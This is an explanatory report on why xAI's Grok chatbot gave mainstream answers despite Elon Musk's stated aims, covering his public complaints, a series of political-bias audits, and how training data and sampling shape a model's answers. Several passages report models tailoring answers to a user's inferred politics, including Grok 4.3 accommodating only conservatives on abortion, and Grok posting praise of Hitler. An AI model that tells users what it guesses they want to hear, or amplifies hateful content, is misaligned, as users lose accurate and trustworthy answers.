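# Why Grok kept giving mainstream answers despite Elon Musk's stated aims

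## What Musk wanted from Grok and what he complained about

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It runs on a series of large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People can use Grok on a website, in a phone app, or by tagging its account on Musk's social network X. Programmers can also send questions directly to the models through a developer interface (API). xAI has released many versions, from Grok-1 in November 2023 to Grok 4.7 in September 2026.

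SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence", after President Trump called for that term (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). This report calls the company xAI throughout for simplicity, since that was its name when Musk made his best-known complaints about Grok.

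Musk wanted a chatbot without the political slant he saw in rivals such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. But Grok has often given mainstream answers, meaning ones that match expert consensus or the reporting of established news outlets, and Musk has publicly objected.

The most widely reported case dates from 17 June 2025, when Grok 3 was xAI's current model. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reconstructs the thread on X. A pseudonymous political account had posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed, and another user tagged Grok and asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly", and gave the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso as examples. It said left-wing violence was rising but was less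 lethal and often aimed at property. It cited Reuters and the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, for the claim about deaths. It added that reporting may be biased and that definitions of violence vary.

Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a ‘major fail’* explains that "legacy media" is his name for traditional news outlets. He added that he was working on it, but his reply gave no figures. Three days earlier he had posted that "the far left is murderously violent". Whether he was right depends on the dataset and on what counts as political violence.

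Another user then asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk. Grok answered that it did not fully agree, and this time it cited a study in PNAS, a scientific journal, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It gave figures of 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths, and said its analysis was based on academic and think-tank data, not media narratives.

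That last assurance deserves little weight, because a chatbot's account of its sources is generated text, not a log of what the model read. (Musk made a similar point in August 2025. After Grok gave users a political reason for its brief suspension from X, he replied that it didn't know the reason.) The conclusion stayed the same while the citations changed from Reuters and the GAO to PNAS and the think tank, which is at least a hint that the named sources did not produce it.

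### Musk's stated aims

In an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News aired on 17 April 2023, Musk announced the project that became Grok under the name "TruthGPT". He said it would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He also told Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, "which is another way of saying untruthful things" (SFist, 2023).

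When Grok appeared in autumn 2023, its selling point was that it was not "woke", a word that Musk and much of the American right use for progressive views on race, gender and inequality that they regard as dogma. Musk added political neutrality to his aims that December, after a chart of political test results placed Grok on the left. He said the chart exaggerated but that xAI was acting to shift Grok "closer to politically neutral", according to Oremus's Washington Post report that month, *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*.

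In June 2025, days after the exchange about violence, Musk went further, writing that the next Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". He asked X users to help train it by sending in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reported that he was still using both older slogans, "politically neutral" and "maximally truth-seeking", that September.

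These aims can require different answers even to ordinary questions. In December 2023 an anti-vaccine influencer asked Grok why vaccines cause autism, and Grok answered that they do not. A truth-seeking assistant has to give that answer, since numerous studies have looked for a link and found none. An assistant that aims for neutrality between two camps might report that people disagree. An assistant built to satisfy the people who had signed up for an anti-woke chatbot would have had to agree with him.

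Musk reconciled truth-seeking with anti-wokeness by treating political correctness as a kind of lying. On that premise the two are a single aim, and an answer that sounds like the establishment press is itself evidence of a fault in the training. Lee (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, took the opposite view in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*.

Both positions seem too sweeping. VentureBeat (2025), in an article openly hostile to Musk's plans, notes that Google's Gemini once drew America's founding fathers as people of various races, and that Google made the system more factual by removing some of the "wokeness". Making a model less "woke" and making it more accurate were compatible aims in that case, but they aren't on vaccines. Whether they conflict therefore depends on the topic, and the conflict is strongest where the evidence favours a conclusion that Musk or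 his audience rejects.

It isn't clear how far Musk accepted that nobody could simply mould Grok to share his opinions. Gold's June 2025 CNN report, *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*, cites an unnamed source who said that advisers had warned Musk of this and that he accepted it. But Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the rival AI company Cohere, told CNN that Musk was trying to make a model that reflects his own beliefs.

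### The complaints

Musk mostly objected in short replies on X, which reporters collected. Oremus wrote about them in December 2023, The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts* covered a case in May 2025, the newsletter Musk Watch covered a second complaint that June, and the Latin Times (2025) covered another in July. All of these complaints were about Grok on X, not the developer interface.

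| Date and model | Question or occasion | Grok's answer | Musk's objection | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023, Grok-1 | The psychologist Jordan Peterson had been using Grok as a research assistant | "Near as woke" as ChatGPT, in Peterson's view | The internet, Grok's training material, is "overrun with woke nonsense" | Oremus |
| May 2025, Grok 3 period | Claims that George Soros, Bill Gates and the Ford Foundation "hijack federal grants" | "No evidence", citing The Atlantic and the BBC | "This is embarrassing" | The A.V. Club |
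| 17 June 2025, Grok 3 period | Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | The right, more often and with more deaths | "Objectively false"; "parroting legacy media" | Gizmodo |
| June 2025, Grok 3 period | A reply that drew on Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog | Information taken from that group | "Your sourcing is terrible" | Musk Watch |
| 10 July 2025, Grok 4 | What is the biggest threat to Western civilisation? | Polarisation fuelled by misinformation and disinformation | "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning" | Latin Times |

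Grok still gives answers that are awkward for its owner. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November 2026 thread in which a user asked Grok whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered yes and quoted the account's posts. Landymore records no objection from Musk. Earlier in the thread, Musk had asked Grok to check a meme about slavery, and Grok had judged it "mostly accurate", although Landymore thought the meme played down the Atlantic slave trade and spread racist myths. So Grok does not always give mainstream answers, at least in recent versions.

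In his objections, Musk did not distinguish between agreeing with experts about a fact, relying on established outlets, and leaning left on questions of value. "Vaccines do not cause autism" agrees with experts and is not a left-wing claim. The May 2025 answer on Soros and Gates relied on The Atlantic and the BBC, but whether its conclusion was right does not depend on which outlet reported it. Users in December 2023 also complained that Grok endorsed the value of diversity programmes. That comes closest to slant, a measured lean of answers towards one political side, though it involves a factual question about what such programmes achieve as well as a moral one.

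Grok's two most famous answers mix fact with judgement. The number of violent incidents is a matter of fact, but someone has to decide which incidents to count. The answer about Western civilisation looks factual because it cites the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* and the political analyst Ian Bremmer's list of top risks, but any ranking of threats to a civilisation depends on a judgement about what is worth protecting. The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His ‘Idiotic’ New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025) notes that Musk's own candidates had included declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy. His complaint about Media Matters was stronger, because it is a campaigning group and not a news agency, although he was suing it at the time.

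The distinction helps in finding the cause, because a model could get its facts from scientific papers, its citations from a search engine and its values from the people who rated its answers.

### How Grok produces an answer

Most of what determines a model's answer happens months before anyone asks the question. In **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of documents, much of it web pages, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. To reduce the penalty, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers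 that determine its output.

This procedure doesn't label documents as true or false. The resulting **base model** is good at writing continuations that resemble the documents in the collection, so it is likely to repeat claims that appear in many of them.

Musk's own favourite explanation is that Grok's answers are mainstream because the web text it learned from is mainstream. He offered it to Peterson in December 2023 and returned to it in July 2025. In the later post, which Social Media Today reproduces, he wrote of a "vast mountain" of left-wing material online, a smaller right-wing one and little in the middle. David Rozado, the New Zealand researcher behind the December 2023 test, also thought that ChatGPT and Grok had probably learned from similar web text.

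A base model continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers use **post-training** to turn it into an assistant. Annotators, whom xAI calls AI tutors, write example answers for the model to imitate and rate the answers it produces. Developers commonly use such ratings to train a **reward model**, which predicts the score a person would give. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the raters or their guidelines favour cautious answers in line with consensus, the assistant will too. However, Musk Watch cites a Business Insider report that xAI had told its tutors to be wary of "woke ideology".

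Some of Grok's training text may have come from rival chatbots. **Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can do it on purpose, but something similar happens by accident when a web crawl collects pages that people wrote with ChatGPT, so the material can enter in pretraining as well as later. Igor Babuschkin, then a leading engineer at xAI, gave this as the main cause in December 2024, saying the company had struggled to filter "biased ChatGPT responses" out of its data. Musk instead blamed the web as a whole.

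Before every conversation, the model receives a **system prompt**, a set of written instructions from its developer. Editing this prompt is the quickest way for xAI to change the model's behaviour because it requires no retraining. In July 2025, the prompt in use on X included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Instructions to give balanced answers or well-sourced claims could also push answers towards the mainstream. The developer interface often comes without the public chatbot's prompt, so comparing the two can help show how much the prompt contributes. The user's wording also affects the answers. After Grok posted praise of Hitler that month, Musk called it "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact reports.

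In **live search**, the model looks up web pages or posts on X and uses their text, along with the question and its instructions, to write an answer. Grok may give mainstream answers because its searches turn up established outlets and official reports, which it then summarises. A source's name in an answer doesn't prove that Grok searched, since a model can produce "Reuters" from its training alone. The June 2025 answer on violence could have come from either. The July answer seems more likely to have come from a search, because it referred to government threat assessments from as late as mid-2025, which were only weeks old.

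Grok may also have given mainstream answers because they were correct. Social Media Today argues roughly that academic studies and journalistic investigations tend to contradict Musk's positions, so there is less evidence for a model to find on his side. Correctness would have to act through some stage of the process that produced Grok's answers, for instance because accurate claims recur across independent documents, or because raters reward answers that survive a check. This explanation therefore overlaps with the web-text one, since the web may repeat a claim because it is true. The two can be told apart only where the usual account is wrong or the question is one of values. Correctness can explain what Grok wrote about vaccines and autism, but not its choice of the greatest threat to Western civilisation.

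## How mainstream Grok's answers were when measured

Musk complained about a handful of answers he happened to see, which can't show whether Grok's answers were usually mainstream. Since December 2023, academics, journalists and one of xAI's rivals have tested Grok more systematically. Nearly all of them measured political slant rather than agreement with expert consensus, so their results are more relevant to Musk's charge of left-wing bias than to his charge that Grok parrots the press. Most also tested Grok through the developer interface rather than on X.

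### Questionnaires

Rozado made the first measurement on 8 December 2023, about a month after xAI released Grok-1. He gave the chatbot the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of more than 60 questions that places people on two axes, economic left to right and socially authoritarian to libertarian. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that Grok and ChatGPT landed close together on the libertarian left, and Grok appeared to be slightly further left. Musk responded to Rozado's chart of the results by promising a more neutral Grok, and said xAI was taking "immediate action". Business Insider reported that he said in a follow-up that the test didn't seem accurate.

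He had a point about the test. It forces the respondent to agree or disagree with each statement, with no option to give the case on each side, as assistants often do with such questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) scores the four possible answers as +2, +1, −1 and −2, and flips the sign where agreement is the left-wing answer, so that positive numbers always mean right. Zero on this scale is not necessarily the centre of any real electorate. The answers may also depend on who the model thinks is asking, which is the paper's main argument, although it tested six other models and not Grok.

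Averaging hides even more, because models that behave very differently can get the same score. In an example from Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), three models can all average 5 on a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). One refuses every question, and testers typically score a refusal at the midpoint. Another gives everyone the same balanced answer. The third gives pro-choice answers to liberals and pro-life answers to conservatives. Timoneda also cites research in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, and a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

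The comparison with ChatGPT is more reliable than Grok's position on the chart, because both chatbots took the same flawed test. Rozado later ran eleven political orientation tests on 24 models, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reports that Grok again scored left of centre, as did most of the others. The early Grok leaned left by these measures, and there is no sign that it did so less than its rivals.

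By July 2025, Grok was to the right of most other models but still left of centre, according to *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems. Promptfoo required Grok 4 and several rivals to take a stance on 2,500 political questions. Grok and Claude Opus 4 were the closest to neutral, but Grok was also the most likely to adopt maximalist positions and to disagree where other models agreed. This makes "closest to neutral" a doubtful description, since strong left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out in an average. A New York Times analysis from September 2025, summarised in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), covered xAI's updates to Grok up to 11 July and also found shifts both to the left and to the right.

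### How the answers looked to readers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) used human ratings instead of questionnaires in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies, including xAI, and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. The participants made 180,126 assessments of whether an answer was slanted and in which direction. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Adding an instruction to be neutral made the answers seem more neutral.

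Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that in this first round, from May 2025, participants saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. The team then repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer, when Grok 4 was xAI's newest. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that Americans now rated Grok the most left-slanted model, after Musk had spent the early summer promising to fix it.

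That is the strongest evidence for Musk's complaint, and it came from ordinary readers. But their ratings measured perception, and a reader who dislikes a true statement may call it slanted. Westwood and his co-authors doubt that this explains their results, because they chose topics that mostly depend on trade-offs between values, and because people from both parties saw slant. That defence is convincing for the death penalty, but less so for some of the other questions, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also answer no to that question, so the answer is mainstream rather than left-wing.

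### Arguing both sides on request

Grok 4 did very well in a test of political even-handedness that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published in November 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with the two prompts in each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. One might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. AI graders checked whether the model engaged equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and how often it refused. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

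The findings that Grok 4 was the most left-slanted model in late summer and almost perfectly even-handed in November are compatible, because the tests differed. Westwood's team asked open questions and let the model choose a side, whereas Anthropic's prompts told it which side to take, or at least which side the user was on. Grok 4 could easily have leaned left by default and still written good essays for conservatives who asked for them.

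Hall objects that companies shouldn't use their own models to decide what counts as biased, and he notes that AI grades often differ from those of real Americans. Anthropic did check its Claude graders against GPT-5 on 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two disagreed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked. Two competitors scored higher than Claude, so the grading didn't obviously favour it. A narrower problem is that the test provides little evidence of how Grok answers when nobody tells it which side to argue.

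### Values in roleplay

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) got a different result again. The researchers placed eight models in 20 imagined situations, such as a town becoming a sanctuary city or a neighbourhood facing a new halfway house. Each situation had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three AI judges scored every response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five that the researchers class as liberal, such as egalitarianism, and five as conservative, such as respect for tradition. To get an overall score, the researchers subtracted 10 from each trait score, multiplied by a weight that was positive for liberal traits and negative for conservative ones, and added up the results. The overall score runs from −100 on the right to +100 on the left.

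Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8 and was the only model below zero. The other seven ranged from about +25 to +39. Grok's scores varied so much between stories that its average was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.27). The paper also gives Grok's score as −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere, so the exact figure is unreliable.

The judges gave a deliberately balanced control response +15.5, however, so zero is not the neutral point on this scale. Measured from that score, Grok is about 23 points to the right, which is more than three standard errors, and Llama, the furthest left, is about 23 points to the left. This correction rests on a single control response, but it suggests that Grok leaned further right than its headline score indicates.

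The choice of traits, on the other hand, makes Grok look more conservative. One of the five "conservative" traits is moral certainty, or how confidently a response states its moral judgements. Grok scored 17.9 out of 20 on it and Claude 10.0. In the version of the results that puts Grok at −17.8, moral certainty accounts for −7.9. A model that defended abortion rights with great conviction would also be scored as more conservative on this trait, so part of what looks like Grok's conservatism is its bluntness. Its positions did still differ from its rivals'. It opposed a $25 minimum wage, a carbon tax and the halfway house, although at least one rival agreed with it on each.

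The results also call for caution because Grok 4.1 was both a contestant and one of the three judges. Khetan and Khetan also acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's tendencies from those of the character it is playing.

### One-sided answers in thirty words

In early 2026 an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". In June the Washington Post tested a later version, Grok 4.3, and found that it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones.

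Schaul (2026) took his questions for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* from the study by Westwood and his co-authors and sent them to six models through their developer interfaces. He asked for answers of no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level (about age 14 or 15), then marked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. SpaceX, xAI's owner, did not respond to his request for comment.

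The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 offered only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers. The figure was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model that the right-wing network Gab says it built on conservative principles) and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% of its answers and presented both sides in the rest. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights.

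The test's word limit greatly affects the results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reran the test on two of the models and removed its constraints one at a time.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
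| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counts as "fringe" here if fewer than 30% of Democrats favour the answer scored as left-leaning or fewer than 30% of Republicans favour the one scored as right-leaning. The question about military conquest is an example. Schaul notes that only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, so Grok's answer probably counted as left-leaning too.

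The essay doesn't include a new test of Grok, so nobody knows how far its 40% would fall. Claude's figure fell from nearly the same level to zero. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the percentages, and only Gemini gave left-only answers less often than Grok. Less than a year earlier, the American public had put Grok at the far left of the major models on the same set of questions. The two tests used different scoring and different answer lengths, so the contrast doesn't prove that Grok moved right, but it fits what other researchers found that summer.

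### Audits from summer 2026

In his own experiment, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, including Grok 4.3 through the developer interface. In most of them, the user revealed a political view through small talk and then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either.

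By that standard, Grok refused to take a position on abortion 85% of the time, and 98% of the time when the user had revealed nothing. Most of its rivals refused about as often; only GPT-5.5 usually took a position. When Grok did answer, its average was close to 0 (always illegal) with strongly conservative users and only about 4 with strongly liberal ones. GPT-5.5's averages ranged from 4.8 to 8.4. Grok's averages come from just 122 answers, and the two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the models tested. A comparison with Grok 3 is consistent with these results, however. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Grok's average position barely changed between the two versions, so an ordinary bias score would not have shown the difference.

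The largest of the 2026 tests concerned Sweden's parliamentary election. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs. In July and August, they collected almost 150,000 texts in Swedish from six models. Another AI model rated each text from +2 (argues only for the proposal) to −2 (argues only against it).

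Grok 4.3 was the odd one out. The researchers correlated each model's average ratings across the 107 proposals with those of the other five. Grok's mean correlation was 0.63, and the others' were between 0.77 and 0.82. The differences were concentrated in migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
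| Imprison children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

A tendency to agree with whatever proposal it is given can't fully explain Grok's answers. In the last two rows, Grok moved in the conservative direction on both proposals, even though agreeing with the repeal is the conservative position and agreeing with a third gender is the progressive one. Compliance may still explain part of the pattern, since many of the supposedly neutral prompts invite agreement (one asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro") and no model argued mainly against any proposal.

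Johansson, one of the researchers, said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Grok's texts showed more of Musk's values. That seems right for those topics, but Grok 4.3 was not a far-right model overall. Across all the issues, it was about equally close to the Social Democrats, who lead Sweden's left, and the Moderates, who lead its right, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the AI ratings against human ones.

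Climate change is one of the few questions with a scientific answer on which Grok has been measured. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini both leaned towards treating climate change as urgent, though Grok did so slightly less strongly in some conditions. Grok was more likely than GPT-5.4 mini to write in favour of a go-slow approach on request, but no more likely to take that view when asked for an opinion. Timoneda found that answers on climate change and on the evil of Nazism mostly stayed the same whoever was asking, although Grok shifted towards the views of climate sceptics more than any other system did when they were the ones asking.

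### Why the tests disagree

These tests measure different things, so their results don't conflict. On abortion, for example, a questionnaire records which answer Grok picks when it has to pick one. Anthropic's method records whether Grok helps campaigners on both sides equally, and the Post's records whether it fits an argument from each side into 30 words. A panel of readers also reacts to tone. Timoneda's figures suggest that Grok 4.3's most common response is to refuse to take a side, which a scorer can read as balance, evasion or a 5 out of 10.

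Forcing a model to recommend a candidate is the most extreme case, because a model that slightly prefers one party in every contest will name that party's candidate nearly every time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (October 2026) reported that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of answers, but this does not show how strongly its ordinary answers lean.

| Date | Model | What the test measured | Grok compared with its rivals | Source |
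| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Grok-1 | Agreement with fixed statements | Matched ChatGPT, or slightly further left | Business Insider |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Forced stances | Right of most, still left of centre | Promptfoo |
| Late summer 2025 | Grok 4 period | Slant as readers saw it | Furthest left of the major models | Free Systems |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | Equal help for both sides | Level with the best | Axios |
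| Early 2026 | Grok 4.1 | Values shown in roleplay | The only one right of zero | Khetan and Khetan |
| June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | One-sidedness of short answers | Fewer left-only answers than all but Gemini | Schaul |
| Summer 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Willingness to take a side on abortion | Usually declined, like most; conservative when it answered | Timoneda |
| July–August 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Stance of Swedish political texts | The outlier, to the right on migration, crime and gender | Bruinsma and colleagues |

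In tests up to late 2025, Grok mostly resembled its competitors or sat modestly to their right, though readers judged it to be on the left. From early 2026 it differed from them on a specific group of contested issues but stayed close to them on climate change. So by the second half of 2026, Grok still mostly gave mainstream answers on settled facts, but no longer did so on migration, crime and gender. This evidence comes mainly from tests of Grok 4.3 on the developer interface. The newer Grok 4.7 has so far had little testing beyond the election study.

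## What the model learns from web text

Musk has blamed Grok's training text since December 2023, the month he opened the chatbot to paying subscribers. He made his remark to Jordan Peterson about "woke nonsense" on the internet on 20 December. The post ended, according to the Spokesman-Review, with "Grok will get better. This is just the beta."

By June 2025, Musk wanted a bigger fix. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes a post from the week before 24 June in which he said there was "far too much garbage" in any foundation model (here meaning a base model) trained on uncorrected data. He promised to have Grok rewrite the data and then retrain on it. On 14 July, five days after Grok 4 came out, he said xAI was finishing a new foundation model, V7, to follow V6, the model behind Grok 4. According to LatestLY, he promised better handling of images and video.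 He made his remark about the "vast mountain" of left-wing material online the same month.

This explanation works only if the text xAI used leans the way Musk says it does and the base model favours mainstream answers before assistant training. Outsiders can check both conditions for models whose developers publish their data, but they can check much less for Grok.

### Why common claims become common answers

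Suppose that 100 passages in the training collection address some question. Of these, 70 give answer A, 20 give answer B and 10 hedge. If the model assigns probabilities a, b and c to these three continuations, its average logarithmic penalty in pretraining is

−(0.70 × ln a + 0.20 × ln b + 0.10 × ln c),

where a, b and c add up to 1. Moving a little probability from one answer to another can lower this penalty until the ratios 0.70/a, 0.20/b and 0.10/c are all equal. That happens only at a = 0.70, b = 0.20 and c = 0.10, so the best the model can do is reproduce the frequencies in its data.

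The average penalty at that point is 0.80. A model that gave A and B a probability of 0.45 each would average 0.95, and one that gave A 0.98 and each alternative 0.01 would average 1.40. Pretraining therefore pushes the model away from both false balance and overconfidence.

The answers that users see can be more one-sided than the data, because developers often use a setting called temperature to make the most probable answers even more probable. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model has learned probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for answers A, B and C, matching their shares of the passages in the data. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 0.91 and B about 0.07. Although one passage in five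 gave answer B, a user who asked the question ten times would on average see it less than once.

The obvious remedy is to change the mix of passages:

| Change to the collection | A / B / hedging passages | Probability of A | Probability of A at temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Double the B passages | 70 / 40 / 10 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Remove half the A passages | 35 / 20 / 10 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
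| Remove 50 of the 70 A passages | 20 / 20 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Removing half the A passages makes the model less certain, but A stays well ahead of B. A developer would have to remove more than 50 of the 70 before B overtook it, so moderate filtering wouldn't reverse the answer. If xAI had filtered moderately, Grok would probably have kept giving mainstream answers, as Musk complained it did.

This toy model leaves out a lot, most importantly context. A real model learns which continuations follow which kinds of text, so it may give A after a question in the style of a medical textbook and B after one in the style of a conspiracy forum. The 70% is an average over contexts, and a user or a system prompt can change the answer substantially without any change to the training data.

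Real models also generalise. Reports of vaccine trials make "vaccines do not cause autism" a more likely continuation even where they don't contain that sentence, so deleting every passage that states a claim might not stop the model from making it. The example also gives each passage equal weight, whereas developers often repeat the sources they value. Post-training and live search can change the answer later.

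### How training text leans

xAI hasn't published the text behind Grok, so the best evidence comes from models with open training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random samples of documents from the data behind three model families: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They picked these because their training sets hardly overlap. After setting aside code, mathematics and text in other languages, they had two AI models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" covering everything that wasn't political at all.

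| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents make up 64% of the politically slanted documents in Dolma 3 and 72% in The Pile, but about 94% of all documents are neither left nor right. Musk was right that the slant is mostly to the left, but his "vast mountain" is an exaggeration, at least for these collections.

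The labels are imperfect. On a set of news articles that people had already rated, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. The models' instructions also list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, but "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States. A classifier that follows this list could count ordinary official language as left-wing, which is the same confusion between mainstream and left-leaning found throughout Musk's complaints.

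The documents also differed in subject, with left-leaning ones dealing more with racial and LGBTQ minorities, renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, markets, Christianity, gun laws and the legal side of abortion. Both dealt with climate protection, the federal government and relations with China. The ratio that matters in the worked example is the one among passages on the question being asked, which could differ a lot from the overall ratio. A model might well have read more right-leaning than left-leaning text about guns.

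#### How much of it is legacy media

Ceron and colleagues also estimated political leaning from the sources of documents. They took the 94 most-visited American news outlets and classed an outlet as left-leaning if human annotators had marked more of its articles as left than as right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3 and 1.34% of those in RefinedWeb, compared with 0.20% and 0.22% from right-leaning outlets. The ratio of left to right was five or six to one, far higher than for documents in general.

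Two details weaken this as evidence for Musk's charge that Grok parrots legacy media. The classification rule counts 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning because it ignores neutral articles, and every article from those outlets then counts towards the left-leaning total. A newspaper with 90 neutral articles, six left-leaning ones and four right-leaning ones would add all 100 to that total.

Most of the left-leaning text came from outside the country's most popular news sites. Even if every document from the left-leaning outlets among those sites were left-leaning, those outlets would account for at most 28% of the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 and 43% in RefinedWeb. The news sites' indirect influence may be greater, because some of the other left-leaning text presumably repeats what they reported.

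#### Filtering for quality

Developers rarely train on the raw web. They remove duplicates and spam and score the remaining pages for quality, often with a classifier that gives higher scores to pages resembling textbooks or reference works. They may also add sources they trust. Ceron and colleagues compared the pretraining data of seven open model families. Four included Wikipedia, three included a large collection of academic papers, and three included a version of the web filtered for educational value.

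Such filters could favour mainstream answers without containing any political rule. In the worked example, suppose a filter keeps 60% of both the A passages and the hedging passages but only 30% of the B passages, because more of the B passages come from badly written pages. That leaves 42 A passages, 6 B passages and 6 hedging passages, and the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.78.

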